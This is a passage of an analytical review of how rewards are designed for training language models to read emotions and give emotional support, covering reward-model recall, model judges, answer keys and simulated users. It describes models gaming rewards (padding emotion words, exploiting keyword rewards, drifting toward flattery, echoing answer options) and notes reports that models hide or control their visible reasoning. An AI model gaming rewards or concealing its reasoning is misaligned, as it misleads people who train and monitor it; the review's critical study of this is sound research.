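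In the paper's other example, a student who has finished her exams writes that some were tough, "but at least it's all over now". The step describes her as relieved and content, and it is labelled True. The label may well be correct, but the evidence is a slight smile and a remark much like Dana's about her deposit.

### Errors that the reward model misses

The reward model, UnifiReward, is a version of the open model Qwen3-VL-8B that the team trained on SER. It judges the three steps in turn, answering "True" or "False" to each, and then compares two replies. The most informative test result is *recall* of the False steps, the share of the steps marked False by annotators that a model also calls False:

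| Model | History | Emotional state | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6% | 4% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL before training | 19% | 19% | 23% |
| UnifiReward, trained without rewritten dialogues | 55% | 22% | 25% |
| UnifiReward, full version | 67% | 30% | 43% |

GPT-4o accepted almost all the steps, perhaps because it had written them. Training on human labels nearly tripled the recall of errors about the history but at first barely changed the recall of errors about the emotional state. One possible reason is that annotators rejected far fewer emotional readings, which left the model fewer examples to learn from. Another is that their rejections followed no pattern detectable in the text.

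The full version was also trained on dialogues that GPT-4o had reworded to suit different personalities, which raised recall for the emotional state to 30 per cent. The rewording was supposed to preserve the feeling in each sentence, and two language models gave the results nearly full marks for keeping the meaning. But no annotator relabelled the steps, and a reserved person's "I'm fine" may not mean the same thing as an effusive person's. Before the team added the reworded dialogues, removing the pictures lowered UnifiReward's recall for the emotional state only from 21.5 to 18.9 per cent.

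The full version's *weighted F1* for the emotional state is 81 per cent, which sounds much better than a recall of 30. The weighted version averages the F1 for True and the F1 for False according to how common each label is. The following approximate counts for the 563 test steps reproduce the published scores:

| | Annotators said False | Annotators said True |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiReward said False | 30 | 24 |
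| UnifiReward said True | 70 | 439 |

For steps that annotators marked True, F1 is 0.90. For those they marked False, it is only 0.39. But the True steps make up 82 per cent of the total, so the weighted average is

$$0.82\times 0.90+0.18\times 0.39\approx 0.81$$

A program that always answered "True" would score about 74 per cent. By these counts, UnifiReward is also wrong nearly half the time when it rejects an emotional reading.

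### What the policy earns

During reinforcement learning, the policy receives 0.5 points for each step that UnifiReward labels True, 0.5 if its reply is at least as good as the reference reply, and 1 if its output is complete. At a recall of 30 per cent, UnifiReward labels 70 per cent of wrong readings of the seeker's feelings True, so they receive the same 0.5 as right ones. On the counts above, it labels about 95 per cent of right readings True, so the average reward is 0.47 for a right reading and 0.35 for a wrong one. The difference is only 0.12 out of a possible total of 3.

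A trained model probably misses the same kinds of wrong reading repeatedly, so the policy can keep giving such a reading without being penalized. "Sad, with moderate intensity" would be a likely example in conversations where most seekers are unhappy. Random misses would mainly slow learning down, as in Rad and colleagues' analysis.

The training method weakens the signal further. The team used GRPO, which samples a group of outputs, here four, for the same conversation and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If UnifiReward accepts the emotional reading in all four, that step doesn't help distinguish them. At the 90 per cent acceptance rate implied by the counts above, this would happen in about two thirds of groups if the four readings were independent, and more often if they tend to be alike.

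GRPO also uses a single total reward for each output here. An output that misreads the seeker but has the best strategy and reply in its group can still score above average, in which case training reinforces all of it, including the misreading. Process supervision is supposed to prevent this by assigning credit to individual steps, but that requires applying each step's reward to that step rather than to the whole output.

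A misreading can earn points twice. UnifiReward judges the reply in light of the preceding steps, and its instructions favour a reply whose strategy follows from them. Wang and colleagues chose this design because separate models for steps and replies sometimes contradict each other. For example, one might reward reasoning that calls for comfort while the other rewards a reply full of practical advice. The design reduces such conflicts, but if UnifiReward accepts a step that misreads a grieving seeker as cheerful, it can then reward a cheerful reply for following from that step.

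All these figures treat the annotators' labels as correct, so even perfect recall would mean only that UnifiReward had learned what observers accept. It has only partly learned this for feelings.

### Better replies

The trained supporter improved on several tests. In ESC-Eval, a language model plays the person seeking support in 656 scenarios, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 grade the supporter on qualities such as fluency, empathy and human-likeness. In SAGE, a simulated seeker keeps a running emotion score, and a conversation fails if the score drops too low.

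| Version of the supporter | ESC-Eval average | ESC-Eval empathy | SAGE emotion score | SAGE failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL before training | 84.2 | 91.2 | 72.5 | 16.5% |
| After imitating SER's replies | 74.0 | 79.9 | 26.0 | 47.5% |
| After reinforcement learning with UnifiReward | 86.6 | 91.0 | 73.5 | 13.5% |
| With a penalty for repetition as well | 88.9 | 92.7 | 85.1 | 4.5% |

Reinforcement learning with UnifiReward reversed the losses from the imitation stage and left the model slightly above its starting point on most measures. Nearly all of the further gain on SAGE came with the penalty for repetition, which lowers the reward for replies that resemble one another or earlier messages. That gain may simply reflect that a less repetitive supporter is more pleasant to talk to. The final gain of 1.5 points in empathy over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

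The empathy grade comes closest to testing the inference, because the top mark requires that the supporter "accurately identifies emotional type and intensity". But a language model grades this accuracy, based on a conversation with another language model. One of the two graders is GPT-4o, which detected only 4 per cent of the wrong emotional readings in SER. It may do better here because the grading prompt is different, but Wang and colleagues checked the grades only against human annotators, who were also outsiders.

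Three annotators also preferred the final model's replies, at least to some extent. They compared it with GPT-4o, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL on 200 conversations with pictures, and Wang and colleagues call its performance competitive. Agreement between the annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.65. They followed the same criteria as the annotators who had labelled SER, so the comparison tested whether the model had learned what such annotators like. This is a fair test of a reply's tone and timing, but weaker evidence on whether the reply would have helped, because no one seeking support took part.

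A model may not need to read a seeker's emotions accurately to reply well. In one printed case, a seeker feels lost in a changed world and misses simpler times. In its emotional step, the model lists sadness, nostalgia and feeling overwhelmed, of moderate to mild intensity. It then replies that feeling overwhelmed is understandable and offers to talk about a routine. The reply would have been much the same if the seeker had been frightened rather than nostalgic.

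The experiments do not show whether the emotional step contributed anything. The team compared versions with and without UnifiReward and the repetition penalty, but never removed only the emotional step or its 0.5 points. A run without those points would show whether the labels improved the replies. Another run, with the emotional labels shuffled between conversations, would show whether their content mattered or the model benefited only from writing about feelings before it answered. Neither run would require new annotation. To test whether the readings became more accurate, real seekers would have to report what they felt at the points where the model states it.

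## Training experiments that use model judges and answer keys

PEER needed twenty annotators to label its steps. Several teams have since rewarded models for reasoning about other people's minds without using human step labels. They check the final answer against a key and use a language model or a simple formula to score the reasoning. This is cheaper, and the teams have used the savings to compare training with and without step rewards, which the PEER experiments did not do for the emotional step. But a model judge has no more access to a person's feelings than an annotator, and its scores often depend heavily on the key.

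### A judge that works from the answer

In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about characters in short stories. The questions test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want, know, intend or feel. The team wrote 800 questions, 143 of them about emotions, and called the collection ToMBench-Hard. They used 700 for training and 100 for testing.

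Before it answers, the model is supposed to reason in four stages. For Dana's message about her deposit, they might look like this:

| Stage | What the model should do | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding cues | pick out the relevant facts | she has £850 back and writes that she is "just glad it's over" |
| Interpreting cues | infer what the person thinks or feels | she feels relieved |
| Clarifying goals | work out what the person wants | she wants to put the matter behind her |
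| Generating a response | choose the answer | share her relief and leave the £350 alone |

An emotional inference step belongs to the second stage. The reward for a whole answer is

$$R = R_{\text{fmt}}\,R_{\text{len}}\left[\,w_o R_{\text{out}} + \lambda\,(w_s R_{\text{struct}} + w_c R_{\text{content}})\right]$$

Here $R_{\text{fmt}}$ scores the format and $R_{\text{out}}$ scores whether the final answer matches the key. The other scores cover the length, structure and content of the reasoning, and $\lambda$ scales the structure and content scores together. The weight on the final answer, $w_o$, is 2. The weights $w_s$ and $w_c$ start at 1 and grow during training, so that the model first learns to answer correctly and is then rewarded more for reasoning well.

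GPT-4o gives the structure score and is instructed to judge the flow of the logic, not the correctness of the answer. It must deduct marks if the reasoning mentions the answer options too early, works backwards from an answer, or skips or repeats a stage. A complete misreading of Dana could therefore earn full marks for structure if its stages came in the right order.

The length score drops sharply when the reasoning is shorter than 400 or longer than 2,500, presumably counted in tokens. This score multiplies the rest of the reward, so a correct answer with a reasoning length of 200 keeps only about 2 per cent of its reward. Many emotional readings need no more than a sentence or two, and this rule rewards the model for writing more about them than it has evidence for.

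Only the content score bears on whether the model has read the character correctly. To produce it, the team gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, each story with its keyed answer and had it write reference reasoning for every stage. They then collected 42,000 samples of reasoning from ten points in an earlier training run, and GPT-5 scored each one from 0 to 1 by comparing it with o3's reference. Reasoning that departs from the reference about what a character thinks or feels can score at most 0.5. The instructions to GPT-5 describe the reference as "human-annotated", although o3 wrote it. The team used these scores and the final answers to build 20,000 pairs of better and worse reasoning, then trained a small reward model to identify the better one in each pair.

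The answer key therefore affects the reward in three ways. It determines the outcome score, guides o3's reference, and helps decide which reasoning counts as better, since most of the preferred examples had to reach the keyed answer. The three reinforce one another usefully if the key is right, but none can correct the others if it is wrong.

The reward model chose the same reasoning as the automatic procedure in 89.2 per cent of 2,000 held-out pairs. Experts checked 200 pairs, and their preferences agreed in 175 (87.5 per cent). With two options and a balanced order, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.75. This is good agreement, but some pairs may have been easy because they compared o3's polished text with a much smaller model's reasoning. The experts had only the story to go on, so their agreement shows at most that the preferred reasoning matches how trained readers would interpret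 the story.

### More benefit for beliefs than for feelings

Wu and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks. The next table gives their overall scores and, separately, their accuracy on the emotion questions in ToMBench, an older public test:

| Version | Overall, 4B | Overall, 8B | Emotion, 4B | Emotion, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.582 | 0.588 | 0.681 | 0.667 |
| Final answers only | 0.633 | 0.700 | 0.629 | 0.688 |
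| Full reward without the content score | 0.652 | 0.702 | 0.619 | 0.676 |
| Full reward | 0.688 | 0.727 | 0.693 | 0.652 |

The full reward gave the best overall results at both model sizes. Rewarding final answers alone produced about 80 per cent of the gain for the 8B model and about half for the 4B model, so the smaller model benefited more from having its reasoning scored.

The emotion questions don't follow this pattern. With the full reward, the 8B model did worse on them than with final answers only, and slightly worse than before training. The 4B model did better. On EmoBench, a separate test of emotional understanding, the 8B model scored almost the same with the full reward (0.701) as with final answers only (0.697). Its improvement came mostly from the 100 test questions of ToMBench-Hard (0.504 to 0.628) and from a benchmark about nested beliefs, such as what one character thinks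 another thinks (0.623 to 0.708). That makes sense, because a reader can often work out a character's belief from who was in the room when an object moved, while feelings follow less strictly from the events of a story.

The team also had people check the reasoning in 80 cases drawn from the eight benchmarks. The 8B model's interpretation was right in 77.5 per cent of cases (62) with the full reward and 71.3 per cent (57) without the content score. Wu and colleagues call this difference "clear causal evidence" for the content score. But even if the two versions differed in only five cases, chance alone would make all five favour the same version one time in sixteen. If the versions also differed in other cases, in both directions, the evidence is weaker still.

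### What a key to a fictional mind establishes

One item in ToMBench-Hard is about Grimmo, a robot who lives underground and has never seen the sky or a human. Glowing fungi grow on the walls of his world. One day he begins to imitate something by stretching out his arms and turning slowly on the spot, like a spinning top or a dancer. The question is what he might be imitating, and the options are a floating cloud, the rotation of a planet, a dancer's turn, and a glowing mushroom spinning in the wind, which is the answer marked correct in the key.

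This story mentions neither wind nor a moving mushroom, and a reader reaches the keyed answer by ruling out the other three, which Grimmo can't have seen. So although an author can decide what an invented robot has in mind, the key establishes only that the mushroom is the best of four options, not that the step "Grimmo has watched a mushroom spin" is correct. Hardly anyone answering without the options would think of that step.

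The printed reasoning shows how this affects the judging of steps. The fully trained 8B model supposes that air currents might make the fungi spin, and picks the mushroom. The version trained without the content score correctly notes that the story describes no such movement, but then absurdly picks the planet. Wu and colleagues present the first as grounded in evidence and the second as a failure of interpretation. That is a fair judgment of the answers, but the first model reached its answer by adding a fact to the story, while the second handled the evidence more carefully until its last step.

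The first model's wording also raises a doubt about how it found the answer. Before naming any option, it writes that the mushrooms could be "spinning in the wind", a phrase that occurs in the item only in the keyed option. Wu and colleagues count how often a model refers to the options to measure whether it reasons from the story, and the structure judge penalises early references. A model can do well on both by using what an option says without calling it an option. The reference reasoning has a related weakness, because o3 had already seen the answer and had to find a path to it from the story. The structure judge is supposed to penalise this kind of backward justification.

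The answer key for a fictional story can also be doubtful. In another item, Isabella loves rainforests and her mother prefers museums. Isabella invites Ethan on a trip, and the key gives a museum tour as the destination. That would make sense if she were inviting her mother, but the story contains nothing about Ethan's tastes. DeepSeek-R1 chose a rainforest trek, which is wrong according to the key. The trained 8B model chose the museums, reasoning that the trip might be a compromise with the mother's wishes, and the paper presents this as an example of human-like social reasoning.

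The answer to an emotion question depends heavily on which words the list offers. In one question, a boy who has missed a week of football practice is afraid that his team-mates have forgotten him, but they run over, cheer and hug him. The options are sad, hopeless, angry, worried, grateful and embarrassed, and the key is grateful. That is clearly the best of the six, though many readers would rather say relieved or happy, which the list doesn't offer. If a model answered without a list and wrote that the boy felt relieved, and o3's reference had been built around gratitude, GPT-5 could give the answer only 0.5, even though relief is at least as good a reading. People matched the key on 91 per cent of the emotion questions. This shows that the questions are answerable, but it is easier to write answerable questions when the author also chooses the competing answers.

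### Explanations written to a required score

*EmotionThinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model's explanations of how a speaker sounds. The model takes a short clip of speech, describes the speaker's pitch, energy, pace, emphasis and words, and then chooses one of nine labels, which include emotions such as sad and angry but also whisper. To build training explanations for 35,000 clips, the team measured these features automatically and gave GPT-4o the measurements, the transcript and the correct label, but not the audio. They told GPT-4o to write as if it had heard the clip and did not know the label, letting the conclusion "arise naturally".

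The team then needed explanations of varying quality to train a judge. They took 20,000 of GPT-4o's explanations and gave them the top mark of 5 on four criteria: agreement with the facts of the clip, quality of interpretation, completeness and fluency. For the rest, they drew marks from 1 to 5 at random and asked GPT-4o to write explanations to match those marks. They used the resulting 101,400 marked examples to train a model with 3 billion parameters as the judge.

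Each mark was set before its text was written, whereas in an ordinary dataset somebody reads a text and then marks it. The marks' accuracy therefore depends on how well GPT-4o can write deliberately poor explanations when instructed to. Two of the instructions also seem likely to shape what the judge rewards. In one, quality of interpretation meant how persuasively an explanation connects the clip to an emotion, "regardless of factual correctness". Under the other, better explanations were to be longer, up to 200 words, while poor ones could stay near 50, so the judge could learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

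Wang and colleagues were aware that such a judge might favour good explanations of wrong answers, and added a safeguard. For each clip the model writes eight answers. Let $\bar R_c$ be the average reasoning score of those with the correct label and $\bar R_w$ the average of those with a wrong one. The reasoning reward for all eight is then multiplied by a trust weight:

$$\tau=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \bar R_c \ge \bar R_w\\[2pt] e^{\,\bar R_c-\bar R_w} & \text{if } \bar R_c < \bar R_w\end{cases}$$

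The weight falls when wrong answers have better-rated reasoning than right ones, but never below about 0.45. The team divides each of the four marks, which run from 1 to 5, by 5 and takes a weighted average, so the reasoning score lies between 0.2 and 1. If every wrong answer had perfect marks and every right one the lowest possible, the difference would be $0.2-1=-0.8$, and the reasoning reward would be multiplied by $e^{-0.8}$, or about 0.45. With more plausible averages of 0.6 for the right answers and 0.8 for the wrong ones, it would be multiplied by about 0.82. Since the weight is the same for all eight answers, the wrong ones still get a higher reasoning reward than the right ones.

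The size of the other rewards is the main protection for the training. A correct label is worth 1, the right format 0.3, and the reasoning at most 0.5. A correct label with the worst reasoning earns at least 1.3, whereas a wrong label with the best reasoning earns no more than 0.8. The reasoning score therefore mostly decides between answers that are equally right or equally wrong. If all eight labels are wrong, the most persuasive wrong explanation earns the most, and the formula leaves $\tau$ undefined because there are no correct answers to average.

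The team measured how much each part contributed:

| Training | Correct labels | Reasoning score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 52.6% | 3.41 |
| Reward for label and format only | 62.9% | 3.45 |
| With reasoning scored by an untrained judge | 66.7% | 3.36 |
| With the trained judge but no trust weight | 67.7% | 3.74 |
| Full method | 68.9% | 3.98 |

Scoring the reasoning raised the accuracy of the labels by 6 percentage points. With an untrained judge, accuracy still rose by 3.8 points, though the reasoning score fell slightly. Much of the gain in accuracy may therefore have little to do with what the trained judge learned about good explanations. The trained judge did raise the reasoning score, but GPT-4o assigned that score partly by comparing each explanation with one it had written, so the model may have learned to explain emotions the way GPT-4o does. Four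 human reviewers also preferred the model's explanations, rating them 4.4 on average, compared with 3.5 for the best of four other models, but they read only 20 outputs from each.

### Labels for acted speech

How much a correct label means depends on where the labels came from. The training clips come from five collections:

| Collection | Who speaks | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | actors in scripted or improvised scenes | what several annotators perceived |
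| MELD | characters in the television series *Friends* | an emotion assigned to each line of dialogue |
| MEAD | 60 actors | the emotion and intensity that the actor performed |
| Expresso | four speakers, reading aloud or improvising | the style of the performance |
| EARS | 107 speakers | the style of the performance, with 22 emotional styles |

The answer key records how a performance came across in the first two, and what the speaker set out to perform in the other three. As with the acted faces in SER, an explanation that ends "this speaker feels sad" can match the key even if the speaker doesn't feel sad. El-Tawil and colleagues compared actors' own ratings in IEMOCAP with observers' ratings, but Wang and colleagues say their IEMOCAP labels came from annotators.

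Such labels suit a system that has to recognise how speech sounds to others, but they are less suitable for teaching a model to explain feelings. In one printed clip, for example, a young woman says she is sorry, but she has just stood in line for an hour, and starts to ask whether there is any way she can do something. The answer key's label is "sad". "Frustrated" seems the obvious word, but it isn't one of the nine labels. Among the explanations the paper prints from other models, two describe her as frustrated, two as sad, two as neutral, and others as angry, contemptuous, confused or exhausted.

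GPT-4o was given the label, and its explanation cites her low pitch as a sign of dejection, describes her frustration as too quiet for anger, and concludes with "sadness or subdued frustration". If the label had been "angry", her emphasis on the word "hour" could have been cited as evidence for it. The trained model's explanation concludes in one printed version that she is sad or frustrated, and in another that she is frustrated or irritated. The second conclusion is arguably the better reading, but it would be counted as an error.

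### Counting and matching words

Some rewards for reasoning need hardly any judgement. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass*, trained a model on text, sound and video with a reward in four parts. One of them counts words. The team made a list of terms connected with theory of mind, such as "belief", "intention" and "desire", and the model earns

$$R_{\text{process}}=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{number of different listed words in the reasoning}}{\eta}\right)$$

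where $\eta$ is a constant that sets how many words earn full marks. Take the sentence "Her intention reflects a desire to be left alone and a belief that nobody cares". It uses three listed words and earns the same whether it is true of the woman or not. "She is tired" might be true and earn nothing. The rule pays for sounding like a psychologist.

Luo and colleagues knew the danger and kept the weight at 0.1, against 1 for the correct answer. They also tried other weights and reported the average score on their benchmark:

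| Weight on listed words | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 63.99 | 64.70 | 63.65 | 62.31 |

At 0.3, the model already did worse than with no reward for words. The team attributes this to the model beginning to put keyword frequency before correct logic. This is a small and fairly clear case of a policy exploiting a step reward, and it was easy to notice because the final answers had an answer key. Without one, the extra psychological vocabulary might have looked like deeper understanding.

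In another part of the same reward, a language model checks whether the reasoning contradicts itself or the material, and a contradiction cuts that part from 1 to 0.1. Adding this check raised the average score by about 3 points, roughly four times as much as the keywords did. An outsider can properly check for contradictions. If a model writes that a man is shouting and the recording shows him whispering, the step is wrong whatever he feels. But "relieved" and "resigned" may both be consistent with everything he says and does, and then the check gives both the same reward.

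*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares five rewards for models that describe emotions in video in their own words. One of them, called the dual reward, compares the emotion words in the model's reasoning with the annotators' labels for the clip, counting near-synonyms as matches. The model is rewarded for mentioning the labelled emotion in its reasoning, whether or not it gives a good reason for it. If the label were happy, for example, "His fists are clenched, so he is happy" would earn the reward.

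This reward improved performance about as much as rewarding the final answer in the same way, which is understandable since both use the same labels and measure. Two other rewards did not help: one for agreement between reasoning and answer, and one from a model judge that compared explanations with the video. Using all five rewards together gave worse results than using a well-chosen pair. Lian and colleagues suspect that current model judges are too inaccurate at this task and add noise.

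The model also learned to pad its answers with long lists of emotion words, because the measure did not penalise synonyms and each additional word was another chance to match a label. The team then reduced the reward for answers with more emotion words than the annotators had used. Under one version, an answer with six words for a clip with two labels keeps a third of its reward. The change stopped the padding and lowered the score on the main test only slightly, from 68.39 to 67.79. Padding is a substantive problem for emotional steps, because someone who attributes relief, sadness, anger and hope to the same person has hardly committed to a reading.

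When Lian and colleagues trained the model to give only emotion words, without written reasoning, it did even better. They attributed this to poor training examples for the reasoning and to the extra text interfering with the model's task. The model could predict annotators' labels without writing an explanation.

### Training on answers alone

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and rewarded only the format and the final answer, not the reasoning itself. The 3,200 training questions concern who believes what about the location of an object. The team kept the hardest kind of question for testing, such as "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?" The stories follow fixed rules about who saw what, so the answer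 keys are about as certain as those in mathematics.

Accuracy rose steeply at every size. The table shows results on the benchmark Hi-ToM, including those for models that the team had simply fine-tuned to reproduce the correct answers, without any reasoning:

| Model | Before training | Rewarded for answers | Fine-tuned on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 40.7% | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| 3B | 39.2% | 81.2% | 87.0% |
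| 7B, long-context version | 40.7% | 84.5% | 86.5% |

The effect on reasoning depended on model size. The 1.5B model's responses became 88.4 per cent shorter while its accuracy nearly doubled, and they often just repeated the answer or parts of the prompt. Lu and colleagues call this reasoning collapse. The larger models kept writing at length, and the long-context 7B model often tracked what each character had seen. GPT-4.1 scored reasoning from 0 to 1 for logic and agreement with the story, and that model's average rose from 0.52 to 0.72. The 3B model's average rose from 0.42 to 0.60, even though it wrote less.

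In a more telling test than GPT-4.1's ratings, the researchers gave the 7B model's reasoning to GPT-4o-mini. Its accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 30.5 per cent without the reasoning to 91.8 per cent with it. Accuracy was still 77.3 per cent after the researchers removed the concluding sentences, which tended to contain the answer, so the remaining steps carried information that another model could use. With the 3B model's reasoning, cut in the same way, accuracy was 55.8 per cent.

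Rewarding only answers can improve the reasoning of a sufficiently capable model, at least when the answers are certain and hard to reach without intermediate steps. The evidence is less favourable when the answer key is a perceived emotion. In the EmotionThinker experiments, rewarding only label and format raised accuracy by ten points but left the reasoning score almost unchanged. In the Social-R1 audit, a model trained on answers alone often chose the right option after a wrong interpretation. Step rewards could therefore improve the interpretations, if the judge can recognise which ones are better.

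The success of plain fine-tuning is also a reason for caution about all these benchmarks. Lu and colleagues suggest that models can answer such questions by exploiting regularities in how they are built, without reasoning about anyone's beliefs. If so, a higher score on a theory-of-mind test is weak evidence that a reward has made a model better at understanding people, whichever part of its output earned the reward. But unlike reinforcement learning, fine-tuning reduced the models' scores on a mathematics test to nearly zero.

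### Judging a reply and judging a feeling

There is good evidence that language models can judge some aspects of empathy well. In *When Large Language Models Are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar et al., 2025), experts, crowdworkers and language models annotated 200 conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. They used four frameworks for describing empathic communication. The experts generally agreed well with one another, though less on vague or subjective criteria. Across all four frameworks, the models came close to the experts' level of agreement and were more reliable than the crowdworkers.

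This task differs from judging emotional inference steps in what the judge can see, which matters if a developer cites the result as a reason to let a model judge those steps. Suppose a man writes that his brother has stopped calling, and a friend answers, "That sounds lonely. What do you think happened?" The reply itself shows whether the friend acknowledges a feeling and asks an open question. All the judges can see the whole reply, and experts are better at judging it because they know what to look for and apply the criteria consistently. Their agreement is a sensible standard, and a model that reaches it can take over some of their work.

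The experts have no more evidence than the crowdworkers about whether the man is lonely, angry or worried about his brother's health. Reliability in judging replies is therefore a much better reason to use a model to reward the plan for the reply (step 4 in Dana's example) than to reward the claim that she is relieved (step 3).

### Whether the model uses the steps it writes

All these rewards apply to written reasoning, but a model may not reach its answer the way it describes. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Results from the smaller models discussed here raise similar doubts. Lu and colleagues' 1.5B model answered well after it had almost stopped writing out its reasoning,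 and Lian and colleagues' model did best with no written reasoning at all.

GPT-4o-mini's success with reasoning written by another model shows only that the text was useful to GPT-4o-mini. Researchers could test whether a model relies on its own emotional step by changing "Dana feels relieved" to "Dana feels resigned" partway through its reasoning and letting it continue. A different reply would show that the step had some influence. If the reply stayed the same, a reward for that step would have improved what the model writes about Dana in its reasoning without necessarily changing how it treats her.

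## Training experiments that use simulated people

A language model can also play the target. This model, the simulator, acts as a person with a problem while the model in training tries to help. It keeps a score for the person's emotional state and updates it after every reply. Suppose it plays Marta, who has missed a promotion and starts at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. The reply "That must sting after the year you've had" might take her to 48, and "Is your CV up to date?" might then bring her down to 43. A developer can give the two replies rewards of +8 and −5. Annotators don't have to work out Marta's score, because the simulator has recorded it.

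### SAGE

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a test of how well models support people that was also used to evaluate PEER. Each simulated user has a personality, a background story, a goal and a hidden intention, such as wanting practical advice or wanting someone to listen. Before the conversation starts, a language model lists the kinds of reply that will raise or lower the character's score. At each turn the simulator, by default DeepSeek-V3, reasons about how the last reply made the character feel, updates the score, and writes the character's private thoughts and next message. The tested model's result is the average final score over 100 conversations.

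The simulator's instructions define the score as a mix of the character's mood and their engagement in the conversation, so a score of 70 would not show whether Marta was relieved, hopeful or just enjoying the chat.

The team checked the simulator against human judgement at 100 points in conversations. Four annotators, who had the same information as the simulator, said whether the score should rise or fall. On average they agreed with the simulator 85.3 per cent of the time and with one another 78.5 per cent. After reading the simulated thoughts, they called 89.5 per cent of the simulator's updates reasonable. So the simulated users react much as readers expect, but the annotators were observers too, and nobody with the problem being discussed took part. The check also covered only the direction of the change, so an annotator who expected a rise would have been counted as agreeing with the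 simulator whether the score rose by 2 points or 20.

Zhang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.82 between the score and the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of a helping relationship. DeepSeek-V3, not a client, filled it in using the private thoughts that the simulator had written. The correlation shows that the simulated scores are consistent with the simulated thoughts, but it isn't evidence that a person would feel the same way.

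The scores depend heavily on which model plays the user. The tested models averaged 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 and 64.8 with GPT-4o. Spot checks suggested this was partly because GPT-4o rewarded superficial reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 was stricter. The rankings of the tested models were more stable, with correlations between simulators from 0.84 to 0.94.

### RLVER

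In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) turned SAGE into a training environment. They wrote 500 training scenarios and rewarded a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the simulated user's final score divided by 100. This is an outcome reward, since a conversation that ends at 80 earns 0.8 whatever steps led there. In the most successful run, the model's SAGE score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations that ended below 10 fell from 76 to 9 per cent. Its score on a mathematics test hardly changed, going from 77.8 to 76.6.

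In that run the model wrote down its thoughts before each reply. Without them it reached only 61.7. But the reward depended on the format of the thoughts and not on their content. If the model had thought "Marta is furious with her boss" when the simulator represented her as ashamed, it would have lost no reward as long as she liked the reply.

The team calls these rewards verifiable. Anyone with the logs can verify what score the simulator recorded, but that score is a language model's judgement of how a character would react.

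During training, praise and what the team calls deep empathy became much more frequent, while advice stayed rare. Wang and colleagues describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, but it could also be partly flattery. The user wants sincere praise in 57 of the 500 training scenarios and wants to hear that they did nothing wrong in another 66, so praise or agreement is the right answer by design in about a quarter of them. The simulator also tends to respond well to general encouragement, even when the supporter has missed what the user wanted.

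The model did learn something about timing. At the start of training, its advice lowered the user's score by about 4 points each time, but by the end it raised the score. One could test how far the same is true of praise by comparing how often the model praises users who want praise and users who want criticism.

The team also built a more reserved simulator, which reveals less and improves its score only when a reply addresses the hidden intention. It accepted 33.1 per cent of a fixed set of replies, compared with 52.4 per cent for the standard one. The table shows how models trained on each did with both:

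| Trained with | Tested on standard users | Tested on reserved users |
|---|---|---|
| Standard users, with written thoughts | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Reserved users, with written thoughts | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Standard users, no written thoughts | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Reserved users, no written thoughts | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training on reserved users gave worse results even when the model was tested on reserved users. The team thinks this is because a weak model seldom pleases such a user and so gets little feedback to learn from. Making simulated people harder to please in order to prevent flattery may therefore make training less effective.

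### MICA and the change in distance

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, reward each reply separately. Their simulated user has three needs: to be understood, to be comforted, and to be encouraged to act. Three coordinates record how far each need is from being met, and the point (0, 0, 0) means that all three are. After each reply, a judge model awards marks that move the coordinates. The distance that remains is

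$$d_t=\sqrt{x_t^2+y_t^2+z_t^2}$$

and the reward for reply $t$ is the reduction in distance, $r_t=d_{t-1}-d_t$.

The obvious alternative is to reward closeness itself, by giving a reward of $-d_t$ after each reply. Suppose Marta starts at (−6, −8, 0), 10 from the goal. The first reply is excellent and gets marks of (3, 4, 0), while the second is weak and gets (0, 1, 0).

| | Position afterwards | Distance | Reward for closeness | Reward for change |
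|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | (−3, −4, 0) | 5.0 | −5.0 | 5.0 |
| Second reply | (−3, −3, 0) | 4.2 | −4.2 | 0.8 |

Rewarding closeness gives the feeble reply a higher score, because it benefits from the excellent one's progress. If the reward is the change instead, each reply gets credit for its own effect. The changes also add up to the total progress, here 5.8, so a model can't gain by upsetting Marta and then calming her.

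Qwen3-8B improved more with rewards for change than with rewards for closeness on EMPA, the test from which the team built its training environment. The model scored 13.3 before training. When the training method compared replies from all turns with one another, it reached 38.5 with rewards for change and 18.2 with rewards for closeness. When the method compared conversations only at the same turn, the scores were much closer, at 34.0 for change and 31.5 for closeness, presumably because those replies came after similar amounts of conversation.

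The full method gives equal weight to a reply's immediate effect and to later progress, which it discounts by 5 per cent per turn, so it can credit a question that helps only later. Qwen3-8B scored 41.5 with this method and 33.7 with standard GRPO, which gave every reply credit for the conversation's total.

The word "state" may suggest more than MICA records. The coordinates are a running total of the judge's marks, so the judge is in effect grading replies. Zhang and colleagues print a conversation in which a woman is delighted to have learned to parallel park. The trained model congratulates her through twelve turns, and eleven of its replies get the same marks, (1, 1, 1). Its first reply, which tells her that this is awesome and a huge step forward, gets a mark for understanding although it contains almost no inference about her.

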